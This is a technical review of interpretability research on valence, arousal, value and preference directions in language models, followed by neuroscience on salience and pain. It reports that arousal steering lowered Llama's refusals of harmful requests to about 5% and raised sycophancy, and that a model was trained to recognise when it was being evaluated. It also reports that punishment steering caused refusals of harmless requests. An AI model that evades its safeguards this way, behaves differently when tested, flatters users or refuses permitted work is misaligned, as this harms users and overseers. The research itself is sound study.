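*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* tries to separate the valence and arousal axes before steering. It starts from GoEmotions, which it describes as 211,225 texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. This number probably counts individual ratings, since Choi and Weber describe the same dataset as 58,009 Reddit comments, each rated by three or five people. The paper builds a difference-in-means vector for each emotion, with the neutral texts as the baseline. It then centres the 27 vectors, finds their principal components, and uses ridge regression to find the combinations of components that best predict Llama's own ratings of the 27 emotion words.

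The first component alone correlated at 0.89 with the valence ratings, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining components raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.87. But these measure the fit to the same 27 ratings used to build the axes. With so few ratings, a regression using ten components and no penalty would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 even if the ratings were random.

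The test on 44,728 words is fairer because it compares the axes with human ratings that played no part in fitting them. The correlations of 0.71 and 0.23 mean that the valence axis accounted for about half of the variation in human ratings, and the arousal axis for only about 5%. The arousal axis also depended more on whose ratings the researchers used to build it. When they replaced Llama's ratings with human ones, the old and new valence axes had cosines above 0.90 at every layer, but the reported lower bound for arousal was only 0.65. The researchers constructed the two axes to be at right angles, so the angle is not evidence that Llama separates valence from arousal.

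Steering gives better evidence of separation. The researchers pushed Llama along each axis while it answered 130 neutral prompts, and another model scored the answers for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. At the strongest push, the scores changed as follows:

| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards good | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards bad | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards high arousal | Negligible | +0.50 |
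| Towards low arousal | Negligible | −0.16 |

Arousal steering changed the intensity of the text without making it noticeably happier or sadder. Valence steering changed both intensity and mood, and steering towards good raised arousal almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did. The researchers attribute this to language, since people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant content as more arousing.

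Arousal steering also changed how often Llama refused harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The refusal rate was 86.5% without steering, 93.5% with a push of 0.3 towards low arousal and 59.5% with a push of the same size towards high arousal. At 0.45 towards high arousal it fell to about 5%, but arousal pushes of that size also produced abnormal text in 29–71% of cases. Steering along any of nine random directions changed the refusal rate by at most 2–3 percentage points. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed the same trend but needed pushes about seven times as large.

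High arousal also made Llama more sycophantic. On political questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 84% with a push of 0.3 towards high arousal and 61% with the same push towards low arousal. The effects were smaller on questions about philosophy, where the rate ranged from 65% to 71%.

These results suggest that arousal differs from stakes. Cahyono and Subramanian's high-stakes direction made Qwen more cautious, while higher arousal made Llama more willing to comply with dangerous requests. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and measured different behaviour. But another result in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* also suggests a difference. When the researchers put sentences such as "Your friend Bob is dead" and "Your sister Alice has gone missing" before the requests, all 15 sentences of this kind moved the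 activations towards bad valence and lower arousal, whereas an importance signal should have risen.

### Does steering only change the words?

The researchers' explanation for the effect on refusal is lexical mediation. Llama's refusals tend to start with certain words, and steering makes those words more or less likely. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in none of the compliant answers, while "Here" marked 19.1% of the compliant ones. To calculate a token's logit, the model multiplies its final activation h by an output vector for that token, u. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, adding αv to the activation changes the logit by:

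α(u·v)

A push along v therefore favours every word whose output vector points partly the same way, whatever the request is about. Compared with the output vectors of compliance words, those of refusal words pointed slightly towards bad valence and low arousal. As the theory predicts, a push of 0.3 towards high arousal lowered the log-odds of starting the reply with a refusal word by 5.63.

The researchers also froze the logits of 21 signature words at their values from the start of the reply. Without steering, this cut the refusal rate from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the logits of 21 random words had no effect. However, a model that cannot raise the logit of "can't" after writing "I" will have difficulty producing the wording of a refusal, even if the rest of its computation would lead to one.

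The reported figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that freezing the words also makes the steering effect collapse. A small push towards low arousal raised refusals from 86.5% to 90.0% normally, and from 26.0% to 44.0% with the words frozen. The effect was larger with frozen words, even on a log-odds scale. Steering may already have changed the frozen values, so some of its effect could still have come through those words.

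Refusal words differ from compliance words by an average of about 0.023 in valence and 0.007 in arousal. Judging by these figures, valence steering should have the larger direct effect, but arousal steering controlled refusal more consistently. The figures also put the line between the two groups at an angle of about 197°, close to the valence axis, whereas the researchers give 256°, much closer to the arousal axis. Lexical mediation probably explains part of the effect on refusal, and the researchers do not claim that it is the only mechanism. It explains the sycophancy results less easily, because those came from multiple-choice questions.

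The same objection applies to any claim that steering has changed a model's estimate of how much a situation matters. If a supposed salience direction points towards the output vectors for "warning" and "carefully", adding it will produce cautious-sounding text even if that estimate stays the same. Cahyono and Subramanian's evidence is open to this objection because it relies partly on such words.

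Researchers could check this by removing the part of the direction that lies along those output vectors and steering again. They could also measure behaviour that doesn't depend on telltale words, such as whether the model looks up a child's weight before calculating a dose.

### Separating the sign and strength of pain and pleasure

Bianco and Shiller studied valence and intensity in a game. Gemma-2-9B had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but the prompt attached pain to option 3 or pleasure to option 2. The prompt gave the strength of the pain or pleasure either as a number from 1 to 10 or as a phrase, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain. They examined the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

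Probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly from the first two layers onwards, but numerical strength was easiest to read in later layers. At the prompt's final token, probes on the residual stream explained at most 65% of the variance in strength for pain, around layers 10–11, and 64% for pleasure, around layers 12–13. Probes on the attention outputs, which carry information from earlier tokens, peaked higher, at 80% for pain and 83% for pleasure. When Bianco and Shiller chose the best of the last five tokens, the residual-stream peaks rose to 71% for pain and 81% for pleasure. For verbal descriptions of pain, the order at the final token was instead easiest to read in layers 1–3.

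*Negative Before Positive* traced negative outcomes to early layers and positive outcomes to middle and late ones. Since even the two signs of valence can peak at different depths, a difference in depth between intensity and valence does not necessarily mean they are represented separately.

To control for vocabulary, Bianco and Shiller used a classifier based only on counts of words and word pairs. Its AUROC for pain versus pleasure was 0.259, which they reversed to 0.741 because a score below 0.5 means the classifier ranks the groups backwards. But every pain prompt contains "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so a working word counter should score 1. The control therefore understates how well the words alone separate the two groups. Bianco and Shiller report no such control for strength, where a probe might just detect the number in the prompt. They also tested the probes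 on the same prompts they had used to fit them.

Even perfect probes for the sign of valence, the strength of pain and the strength of pleasure would not show whether Gemma has a separate signal for intensity. All three could be reading a single valence number that runs from −10 for the worst pain to +10 for the greatest pleasure. To find an unsigned signal, researchers would have to train a probe on the strength of pain and test it on pleasure. The probe would rank the pleasures correctly if it had learned a shared intensity signal, but in reverse if it had learned the single valence number.

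Bianco and Shiller steered with the difference between the averages for pleasure and pain, not with a direction for intensity. At layer 15, a push of 200 units changed the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3" from 1.25 to 2.19, and the opposite push changed it to −0.31. Small pushes did almost nothing, and at layer 13 the effect was reversed. As a check, they pushed equally hard along the difference between the output vectors for "2" and "3", which raised the logit gap to 51.

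Gemma's choices barely depended on how strong the pain was. Without pain or pleasure in the prompt, it chose option 3 every time. With pain attached, it chose option 3 in only 2 of 897 valid answers, although the pain ranged from barely noticeable to the worst imaginable. For pleasure, its choices depended heavily on how the scale was worded. Gemma gave up a point for pleasure 98% of the time when the strength was a number, but only once in 400 answers when it was a phrase.

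## Do models track whether things are going well for their goals?

The best-studied evaluative directions in language models have a sign, separating success from failure, acceptable claims from unacceptable ones, or tasks a model would choose from tasks it would avoid. A study needs good, neutral and bad cases to distinguish these directions from ones that track salience, and not every study includes all three.

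With all three, a researcher can split the response into two parts. Let g be the average activation for good outcomes minus the average for neutral ones, and let b be the same difference for bad outcomes. Then:

s = (g − b)/2, u = (g + b)/2

The signed part, s, enters g and b with opposite signs, while the unsigned part, u, is the change they share. If s and u are at right angles, the cosine between g and b is:

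(|u|² − |s|²) / (|u|² + |s|²)

This is −1 for a purely signed representation and 1 for pure salience.

Steering a model both ways along a single direction can't show whether that direction tracks how much a situation matters or how well it is going, because opposite effects would fit either one. Even with a salience direction, a push one way should make the model treat a situation as more important, and a push the other way should make it treat the situation as less important. A more informative test is to compare a vector for good outcomes with a vector for bad ones, each measured from neutral, and see whether they have the same effects or opposite ones.

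### Reward and punishment in a neutral maze

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) gives a fuller account of the study behind *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. The researchers wanted to isolate the effect of reward on a model, which is hard with ordinary training data because rewarded text usually also differs in meaning from punished text. So they built a maze out of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. A triangular ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt brought neither. At each step, the model chose to go north, south, east or west. Several models learned to reach the rulers and avoid the card indexes through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely.

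The researchers then averaged the activations for moves that ended on each kind of tile. With a₊ for rewarded moves, a₋ for punished ones and a₀ for neutral ones, their two vectors are:

v₊ = a₊ − (a₋ + a₀)/2

v₋ = a₋ − (a₊ + a₀)/2

The vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. That looks like strong evidence against salience, but the formula itself favours the result. Written in terms of the two parts, v₊ is 1.5s + 0.5u and v₋ is −1.5s + 0.5u, so the signed part counts three times as much as the unsigned one. If s and u are at right angles, the cosines are:

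| Length of u relative to s | Cosine when each group is compared with neutral | Cosine between v₊ and v₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.38 |

A network whose salience signal was as strong as its valence signal would still give a cosine of −0.80.

Han and colleagues also ran the fairer comparison, subtracting only the neutral average, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. This rules out the vectors representing salience alone, but salience could still be a component. The neutral average lay somewhere between the averages for rewarded and punished moves, but off the straight line joining them. Rewarded and punished moves therefore seem to differ from neutral ones partly in the same way. That shared difference could reflect importance, or something more mundane, such as how often each kind of tile appears.

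No published experiment appears to have tested what this shared part responds to. A test could make some rulers add ten times as much reward as others, and some card indexes subtract ten times as much. If the shared part is a salience signal, it should grow with the size of both the gain and the loss. The study also did not establish whether the signed vectors follow the total reward of a run or only the kind of tile it ends on.

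### What the maze vectors do outside the maze

The punishment vector makes words about failure and impossibility more likely, and its direction partly overlaps with those of vectors for negative emotions. When Han and colleagues steered models with it, the models described themselves more negatively, expressed less confidence, refused more harmless requests, and backtracked far more than the problem required. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

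The effects of the reward vector make it unlikely that the punishment vector is a salience direction. Refusing and backtracking could also be signs that a model is treating a task as important, but if large rewards and large punishments both made a situation matter more, steering with either vector should have produced some of the same caution. However, the two vectors are nearly opposite, so adding one is almost the same as subtracting the other, and the steering results add less independent evidence than they seem to.

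In models trained on the maze, readings along the reward vector were also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Stakes are a poor explanation for this difference, since a wrong answer to a quiz question matters no more than a right one. The difference remained when the researchers compared answers given with similar confidence, so confidence alone doesn't explain it either.

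Han and colleagues argue that the training did not create the axis. Vectors taken from the same tiles before training had little connection to emotion, because the emoji did not yet predict anything. But adding the trained model's vectors to the untrained model changed its sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals. Training had apparently linked the tiles to a direction that could already affect behaviour. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so chatbot training is not the source either.

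This is good evidence that the untrained model can respond to the direction. It is less clear whether the model normally relies on it, because Li and colleagues removed a similar direction at one layer and saw hardly any change in how a model moved through their maze.

Parts of the result could have other explanations. The effects persisted when the researchers swapped which emoji brought reward and which brought punishment, which is evidence against the explanation that they came from the emoji's emotional associations. They also persisted across model sizes, model families and training algorithms, and largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples of good moves. So the axis is not specific to learning from reward. Reward may also change other directions that nobody has interpreted. The researchers found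 no clear sign that the trained models liked the ruler emoji outside the maze, which counts slightly against the idea that the training gave them a general goal.

### An axis for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a related direction without training a model on rewards. They use "value" as in reinforcement learning, where it means the reward a system can expect from its current position. For a language model, they take it to mean how likely the current approach is to succeed.

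The data are 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. After each attempt, the player receives +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, so the researchers could decide when the player would discover the rule. They ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. The value axis is the average activation after the word or symbol that satisfies the rule (the dash, for example) minus the average before it.

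At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated the two sets of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 rules not used to build it. But the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position would also separate them well. The words the axis makes more likely help only a little in interpreting it. They include the Chinese for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", which suggest encouragement, but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission".

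The tests on other tasks are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, ten times each. In about a third of the attempts, the model backtracked with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These attempts had lower readings on average, and the reading fell sharply just before the model backtracked. The reading was higher on "yes" than on "no" when the researchers asked whether an answer was correct, but higher on "no" when they asked whether it was incorrect, so the axis does not just track agreement.

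They also compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. Readings tended to be higher for the correct versions, and the gap was largest, at 1.05 standard deviations, when they shuffled the lines. Replacing variable names with single letters produced a gap of 0.69, larger than the gaps for logical bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so the axis partly tracks whether code looks well written.

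Steering towards high value made backtracking less common and solutions shorter, with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

The axis was built by comparing two kinds of token in successful attempts. This is closer to comparing good with neutral than good with bad, so a salience signal that marked the moment of success could give the same direction. Later tests included solutions that go wrong. A salience signal should rise in those cases, because a mistake is an important event, but the value reading fell below its earlier level. This is indirect evidence that the signal is signed.

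Real prompts gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues measured the axis just before Qwen replied to each of about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The highest readings came from requests to extract a figure from a passage and put it in a fixed format. Among the lowest were "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The Taiwan question is politically sensitive and the synopsis is low stakes, but both give the model little indication of what a good answer would look like. The pattern was absent in the base version of Qwen, which had not been trained as a chatbot.

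A result on test-awareness is also evidence against the interpretation that the axis tracks stakes. A Nemotron model was trained to treat any mention of "Wood Labs" as a sign that it was being evaluated. Its value readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher on prompts that mentioned Wood Labs than on ordinary prompts. If the axis tracked real consequences, the evaluation prompts should have scored lower.

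### What preference training does to the value axis

Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of Qwen to each favour one word, such as "accordion". They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After training, the copies chose their favoured word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The favoured word had the highest value reading among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%, which still leaves most of the choices unexplained.

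The training also affected unrelated work. When the researchers asked a copy to use its favoured word in variable names, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as it would if steered towards high value. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when told to use it.

In one experiment, the researchers steered the favoured word in the user's prompt, before the model had answered. The original Qwen chose the word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when they steered hard in either direction. An equal drop in both directions is more typical of general disturbance than of a change in salience, since raising the word's salience should make it stand out and lowering it should do the reverse.

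Jiang and colleagues also built a "boundary axis" by comparing the first paragraph written after positive feedback with the one before it. Steering the word along this axis raised the choice rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, while the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course of action. Signed directions may therefore track more than one quantity.

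The negative end of the value axis might instead track how much care a task needs, and none of these tests rules this out. Steering towards low value makes a model check its work and explain its code, which it would also do if it treated the task as needing care. The tests can't separate the two explanations because a solution that is going badly always needs more care. One could separate them by giving the model a problem it can solve easily, once as a puzzle and once as part of the software for a hospital drug pump. Its confidence should be high both times, but the drug pump version should need more care.

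### An axis for both "good" and "true"

Some signed directions concern judgement rather than success or failure at a task. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They chose 134 statements with roughly balanced support and opposition, and calculated the principal components of the activations at the last token.

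At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. Steering along the first component also changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines and which word it picked from pairs like "correct" and "incorrect". It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana".

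The same direction separated true statements about alphabetical order from false ones, which is why Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis. Its readings correlated at 0.995 with those from an axis built for truth, and at 0.96 with those from an axis built for word valence. These figures overstate how similar the axes are. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give almost perfectly correlated readings, even if the directions are 60 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues accept that the axes are not identical.

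Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model claimed that I comes before H. On a factual question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered one way and their membership in the same group when steered the other. Steering had similar effects in eight models from four families. In the smallest of them, readings along the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the truth, so "assent" seems to describe the axis better than "truth".

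The word "good" also needs care because a direction for it can combine several kinds of approval, and pleasantness need not be the main one. *Value Entanglement* (2026) studies models that mix up moral, grammatical and economic value, and tests whether the valence (emotional tone) of the sentences explains the mixing. For grammar, moral content explained it and valence did not. For economic value, valence may contribute in some models, since valence and economic ratings were correlated in 8 of the 19 models that mixed morality with economics.

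The valence-assent axis must be signed, because its data include support and opposition in similar numbers and the readings range from one to the other.

The second principal component seemed to vary with how strong the judgement was, which is the best hint of an unsigned signal in any of these studies. Lu and colleagues suggest that it encodes "evaluative intensity", perhaps something like confidence, and describe the analysis as preliminary. The pattern could be a statistical artefact, because when data lie along a curved line, the second principal component often forms a U shape against the first, whatever the data are about. Strength of judgement is also different from importance, since a model can firmly reject the claim that two plus two is five when nothing is at stake. A researcher could test whether the component tracks importance by comparing its readings on trivial and serious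 claims that the model accepts or rejects equally firmly.

### A preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let each model pick which one to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for every task, which is higher the more readily the model picks it. They then trained a regression to predict the utilities from the activation on the token that ends the user's prompt. The regression's weights form the preference vector.

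On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. Regressions on a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about, did worse.

To test whether the vector represented the model's evaluation of the tasks or only their content, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. When they told a model that it adored cheese, the vector's readings for cheese-related tasks rose. Across many such instructions, changes in the readings correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

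In a stronger test, the researchers wrote replies to 500 harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics. In Gemma's normal persona, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, harmful exchanges scored 1.15 higher. For the text encoder, the evil persona shrank the gap from 3.23 to 1.01 but did not reverse it.

Steering gave the largest effects of any study discussed here. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Steering at 6% of the typical activation length made Gemma choose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%, and a random direction had no effect. When the researchers steered only one task in a pair of harmless ones, subtracting the vector could stop the model from choosing that task altogether,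 but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that the model already valued most harmless tasks about as highly as it could.

The same vector also steered choices under six other personas. But the method did not steer Qwen this way, and on Qwen the vector did not transfer to a persona created by fine-tuning rather than prompting. Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated probes that predicted preferences on similar data, so they don't claim this direction is the only one.

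A salience signal could explain part of the steering result, since a model might pick a task because it stands out. It explains the readings less well. Harmful requests are usually more serious, yet they scored lower in the normal persona, and changing the persona reversed the order for the same requests. Asking the model to name the task it would least like to do would further separate salience from preference. Steering along a salience direction should still make the model more likely to name the steered task, while steering along a preference direction should make it less likely to do so.

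Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to signed utilities. In their current form, these utilities can't reveal an unsigned signal, because choices between pairs depend only on differences. If tasks A and B have utilities of 3 and 1, the model will make the same choices as if they had utilities of 1 and −1, even though A is further from zero than B in the first case and equally far in the second. A researcher therefore needs to know the neutral point before measuring a task's distance from it. *AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point that separates experiences models treat as good for them from those they treat as bad. If a similar point exists for tasks, researchers could fit a second probe to the distance from it and check whether that probe predicts anything the signed one misses.

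### Designing experiments on functional welfare

In July 2026, researchers proposed requirements for experiments that try to improve a model's functional welfare. The first is that an intervention should move several measures in the same direction, including the tone of the model's replies, its confidence, its refusals of harmless requests and its backtracking. Training a model to stop expressing frustration would not be enough if its refusals and backtracking stayed the same.

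The second requirement is that the model should still recognise failure. This is a problem for pushing a model up the functional welfare axis, because the axis also responds to whether answers are correct. Suppose a model keeps failing a programming test, and researchers shift its activations towards those of a successful attempt. Its tone may improve and it may stop backtracking, but it may also submit broken code with complete confidence. The proposal therefore separates noticing failure, which should stay intact, from excessive reactions to it, such as refusing a harmless request afterwards.

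The two requirements conflict. Instructing a model to be cheerful probably doesn't affect how it monitors failure, but it may change only the model's tone. Steering changes many behaviours together but may make the model misjudge how well it is doing. The researchers favour a compromise, synthetic document fine-tuning, which would train the model on many invented texts to teach it that failures are normal and often useful.

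To test this, they would steer a treated model and an untreated one with Han and colleagues' punishment vector, then compare the two on the measures in the first requirement and on a new test of whether each model can recognise its own mistakes. They would first check that the vector moves both models equally far along the axis, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and the same vector might simply have less effect on the treated model. They would also judge success on measures not used in the training.

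The proposed experiment would vary how well things are going but not how much is at stake. Giving both models a trivial and a serious version of each task would vary the stakes too. If the punishment vector signals failure, steering with it should lower a model's confidence in its answer about equally for a crossword clue and a drug dose. If part of the vector signals importance, steering with it should make the model treat the crossword clue more like the drug dose, for instance by checking its answer even when it is sure the answer is right.

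## What does salience mean in brain science, and which labels failed there?

Neuroscientists use the word "salience" for several quantities, which they measure in different ways. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, distinguish three. Perceptual salience makes a moving object or a coloured light stand out, even if it leads to nothing good or bad. Motivational salience is the unsigned quantity with a U-shaped response, high for both rewarding and unpleasant events. Incentive salience applies only to desirable things. For a thirsty monkey, the three might differ like this:

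| Event | Perceptual salience | Motivational salience | Incentive salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright flash that predicts nothing | High | Low | Low |
| A dim light that predicts juice | Low | High | High |
| A dim light that predicts a puff of air in the face | Low | High | Low |

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed the idea of incentive salience to explain how dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release, affects motivation. Researchers study this by interfering with dopamine, for example with drugs, and watching how animals behave. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues conclude from such work that dopamine is critical for making an animal "want" a reward, meaning that the animal acts to get it. But releasing dopamine does not always cause pleasure, so an animal can want something without "liking" it more.

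Incentive salience would be a poor measure of importance because it stays low even for serious threats. In a language model, it would probably look more like Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, which predicts which tasks a model picks, than like a stakes direction.

### Signed and unsigned signals in dopamine neurons

Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, looked for signals of value and salience in single neurons. They trained two monkeys on three cues that predicted apple juice with probabilities of 100%, 50% and 0%, and three others that predicted a puff of air to the face with the same probabilities. The monkeys licked more in anticipation when juice was more likely and blinked more when an air puff was more likely, so they had learned what the cues meant.

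The researchers recorded from 103 neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons by their electrical properties. They grouped the neurons by their response to the cue that always preceded an airpuff. The response of 41 neurons did not change significantly, and the other 62 fell into two groups:

| Response to the certain-airpuff cue | Neurons | As juice became more likely | As an airpuff became more likely |
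|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited | 24 | Activity rose | Activity fell |
| Excited | 38 | Activity rose | Activity rose |

The inhibited neurons behaved like a value signal and the excited ones like a salience signal. Uncertainty doesn't explain the excited group's activity well, because the outcome is least certain at 50% and their activity was highest at 100%. Both groups responded to the juice cues in much the same way, so an experiment with only rewards would have missed the difference.

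The groups changed when the researchers measured responses to the airpuff itself. An unexpected airpuff inhibited 47 neurons and excited only 11, so a neuron could respond like a salience neuron to the cue and like a value neuron to the airpuff. The neurons that the airpuff excited also did not respond when an expected outcome did not arrive, although the loss of expected juice presumably matters to a thirsty monkey.

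Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that the excited neurons' responses to cues may reflect motivational salience, partly because those responses were related to how quickly the monkey looked at the cue. This relationship appeared only after the monkey had learned to associate the cue with juice or an airpuff. They say the interpretation may not hold for responses to the juice or airpuff itself.

Most neurons of both kinds also respond quickly to unexpected sights and sounds, which Bromberg-Martin and colleagues call an "alerting" response. In one experiment, a loud click excited a cat's dopamine neuron while the cat was resting quietly, but not while it was preoccupied with food it could not reach. In another, a cue that predicted nothing still excited salience neurons in monkeys, apparently because it looked slightly like the meaningful cues. When a warning signal one second earlier made the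 timing predictable, the neurons responded to the warning and stopped responding to the neutral cue. One neuron's response can therefore reflect first that something might be important and, moments later, what it means, so averaging over the whole response would mix the two.

### How the salience network got its name

The salience network is a group of brain regions centred on the anterior insula, in a fold at the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's inner surface. Seeley, Menon and colleagues identified it in *Dissociable Intrinsic Connectivity Networks for Salience Processing and Executive Control* (2007) using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

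Fourteen volunteers rested in the scanner for four minutes with their eyes closed. The researchers chose a small area in the insula region and another in the prefrontal cortex, then looked for places where the signal rose and fell with the signal in each area. Difficult tasks often activate both areas, but at rest they belonged to two largely separate networks. A different statistical method gave similar maps in another 21 people. The researchers called the first network the salience network and the second the executive-control network.

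They did not vary how salient anything was. They chose the name partly because earlier studies had found activity in the same regions during pain, hunger, pleasant touch, social rejection and enjoyable chills from music. Fifteen of the volunteers also rated their anxiety just before the scan. More anxious people had stronger connectivity in the anterior cingulate part of the salience network, but anxiety was unrelated to connectivity in the executive-control network. Speed on a puzzle that requires switching between numbers and letters was related to connectivity in the executive-control network but not in the salience network. This is good evidence that the networks differ, but anxiety is unpleasant as well as intense, so the correlation cannot show that the salience network tracks salience in particular.

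Seeley (2019) explains in *The Salience Network* that the researchers used "salience" because "homeostatic relevance network" was a mouthful. Homeostatic relevance means relevance to keeping the body in a stable condition, which is narrower than the stakes of a conversation. The best evidence that the network is unsigned is a 2013 analysis by Bartra and colleagues, published six years after the network was named. It combined about 206 fMRI studies and found that the anterior cingulate and anterior insula respond to salience regardless of value.

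It is still unclear what the network does with that information. In one study, doctors electrically stimulated the anterior cingulate in patients with epilepsy. This is roughly the brain equivalent of steering a model. The patients felt that a challenge was looming and wanted to persevere, and their hearts beat faster. The region might represent the importance of a challenge, prepare the body to meet it, or do both. Seeley says that researchers have found it hard to separate these two roles, and that the network's essential functions remain uncertain.

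For years, many researchers also assumed the network was the same as a neighbouring one that helps people stay on task. This may help explain why *Brain Networks of Novelty-Driven Involuntary and Cued Voluntary Auditory Attention Shifting* found more activity in the anterior insula when people deliberately shifted their attention after a cue than when an unexpected sound drew it. The unexpected sounds were the most salient in the experiment, so a simple salience detector should have responded more to them. The study instead assigns the anterior insula a role in voluntary control.

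### The pain matrix

Researchers gave many of the same regions another name, the "pain matrix". The idea goes back to Ronald Melzack, who wanted to explain why people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, Melzack proposed that pain comes from patterns of activity in a network across much of the brain. Later researchers often treated the matrix as a list of regions, including the insula, the anterior cingulate and the areas that process touch, and read activity in them as a sign of pain.

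Two main arguments supported this reading. Activity in these regions tends to increase as people report more intense pain, and things that reduce pain, such as hypnosis or distraction, also tend to reduce the activity. But a salience signal would behave in much the same way, because a hotter probe on the skin is harder to ignore and someone who is distracted pays less attention to it.

*A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the pain matrix* (Mouraux et al., 2011) compared the brain's responses to painful stimuli with its responses to touch, sounds and lights. Most of the response to pain also occurred with the other stimuli. The study found that this shared activity was related to how salient a stimulus was, whatever it felt like. A small part of the response was specific to bodily sensation, which includes harmless touch as well as pain.

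*From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a June 2026 review, also notes that the size of the brain's response does not always match how much a stimulus hurts and is highly sensitive to novelty, expectation and attention.

In *hard to ignore*, Cocks quotes a 2015 review that still considered pain the most likely explanation for activity in the pain matrix. Cocks contrasts it with a 2016 study in which Salomons and colleagues applied noxious pressure to people born unable to feel pain. Activity across the matrix did not differ significantly between these people and the control group. People with this condition can usually still feel touch, so a hard press could be salient to them without hurting. Because the condition is very rare, studies of it tend to be small and could miss a modest difference. Even so, normal activity in people who feel no pain is strong evidence against interpreting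 that activity as pain.

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient reported pain, grimaced, cried out and pulled away as other people do, and sometimes reacted excessively. The patient clearly still suffered, which is evidence against theories that these regions produce the unpleasantness of pain. The researchers suggest that the regions may help to regulate pain instead. A single damaged brain may have adapted in unusual ways, so the case is better evidence that the regions are not essential than it is for any particular account of what they normally do.

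Discover's *The Myth of the Brain's Pain Matrix?* covers recordings from inside the human insula, where responses were not specific to painful stimuli either, and suggests "salience matrix" as a new name. It adds that this name would have problems too. One problem is that the experiments behind the name mostly show that the regions respond to many kinds of striking event. Such events also tend to be surprising, draw attention and prepare people to act, so the regions could be tracking any of these.

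### A pattern trained to recognise pain

The pattern of activity across a set of brain regions can identify pain even when their total activity cannot. Suppose painful heat produces activity of 6 in one region and 4 in another, while a loud bang produces 8 and 2. The total is 10 both times, so it cannot distinguish them. But if we multiply activity in the first region by −1 and in the second by 2, then add the results, we get 2 for the heat and −4 for the bang.

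Wager and colleagues took this approach in 2013 with the neurologic pain signature, which they trained to predict pain from fMRI data. Like a linear probe, it gives each part of the input a weight. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* lists the main regions where activity raises the predicted pain, including the thalamus, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex. The signature therefore overlaps with the old pain matrix, but unlike the matrix, it depends on the detailed pattern of activity across these regions and some others.

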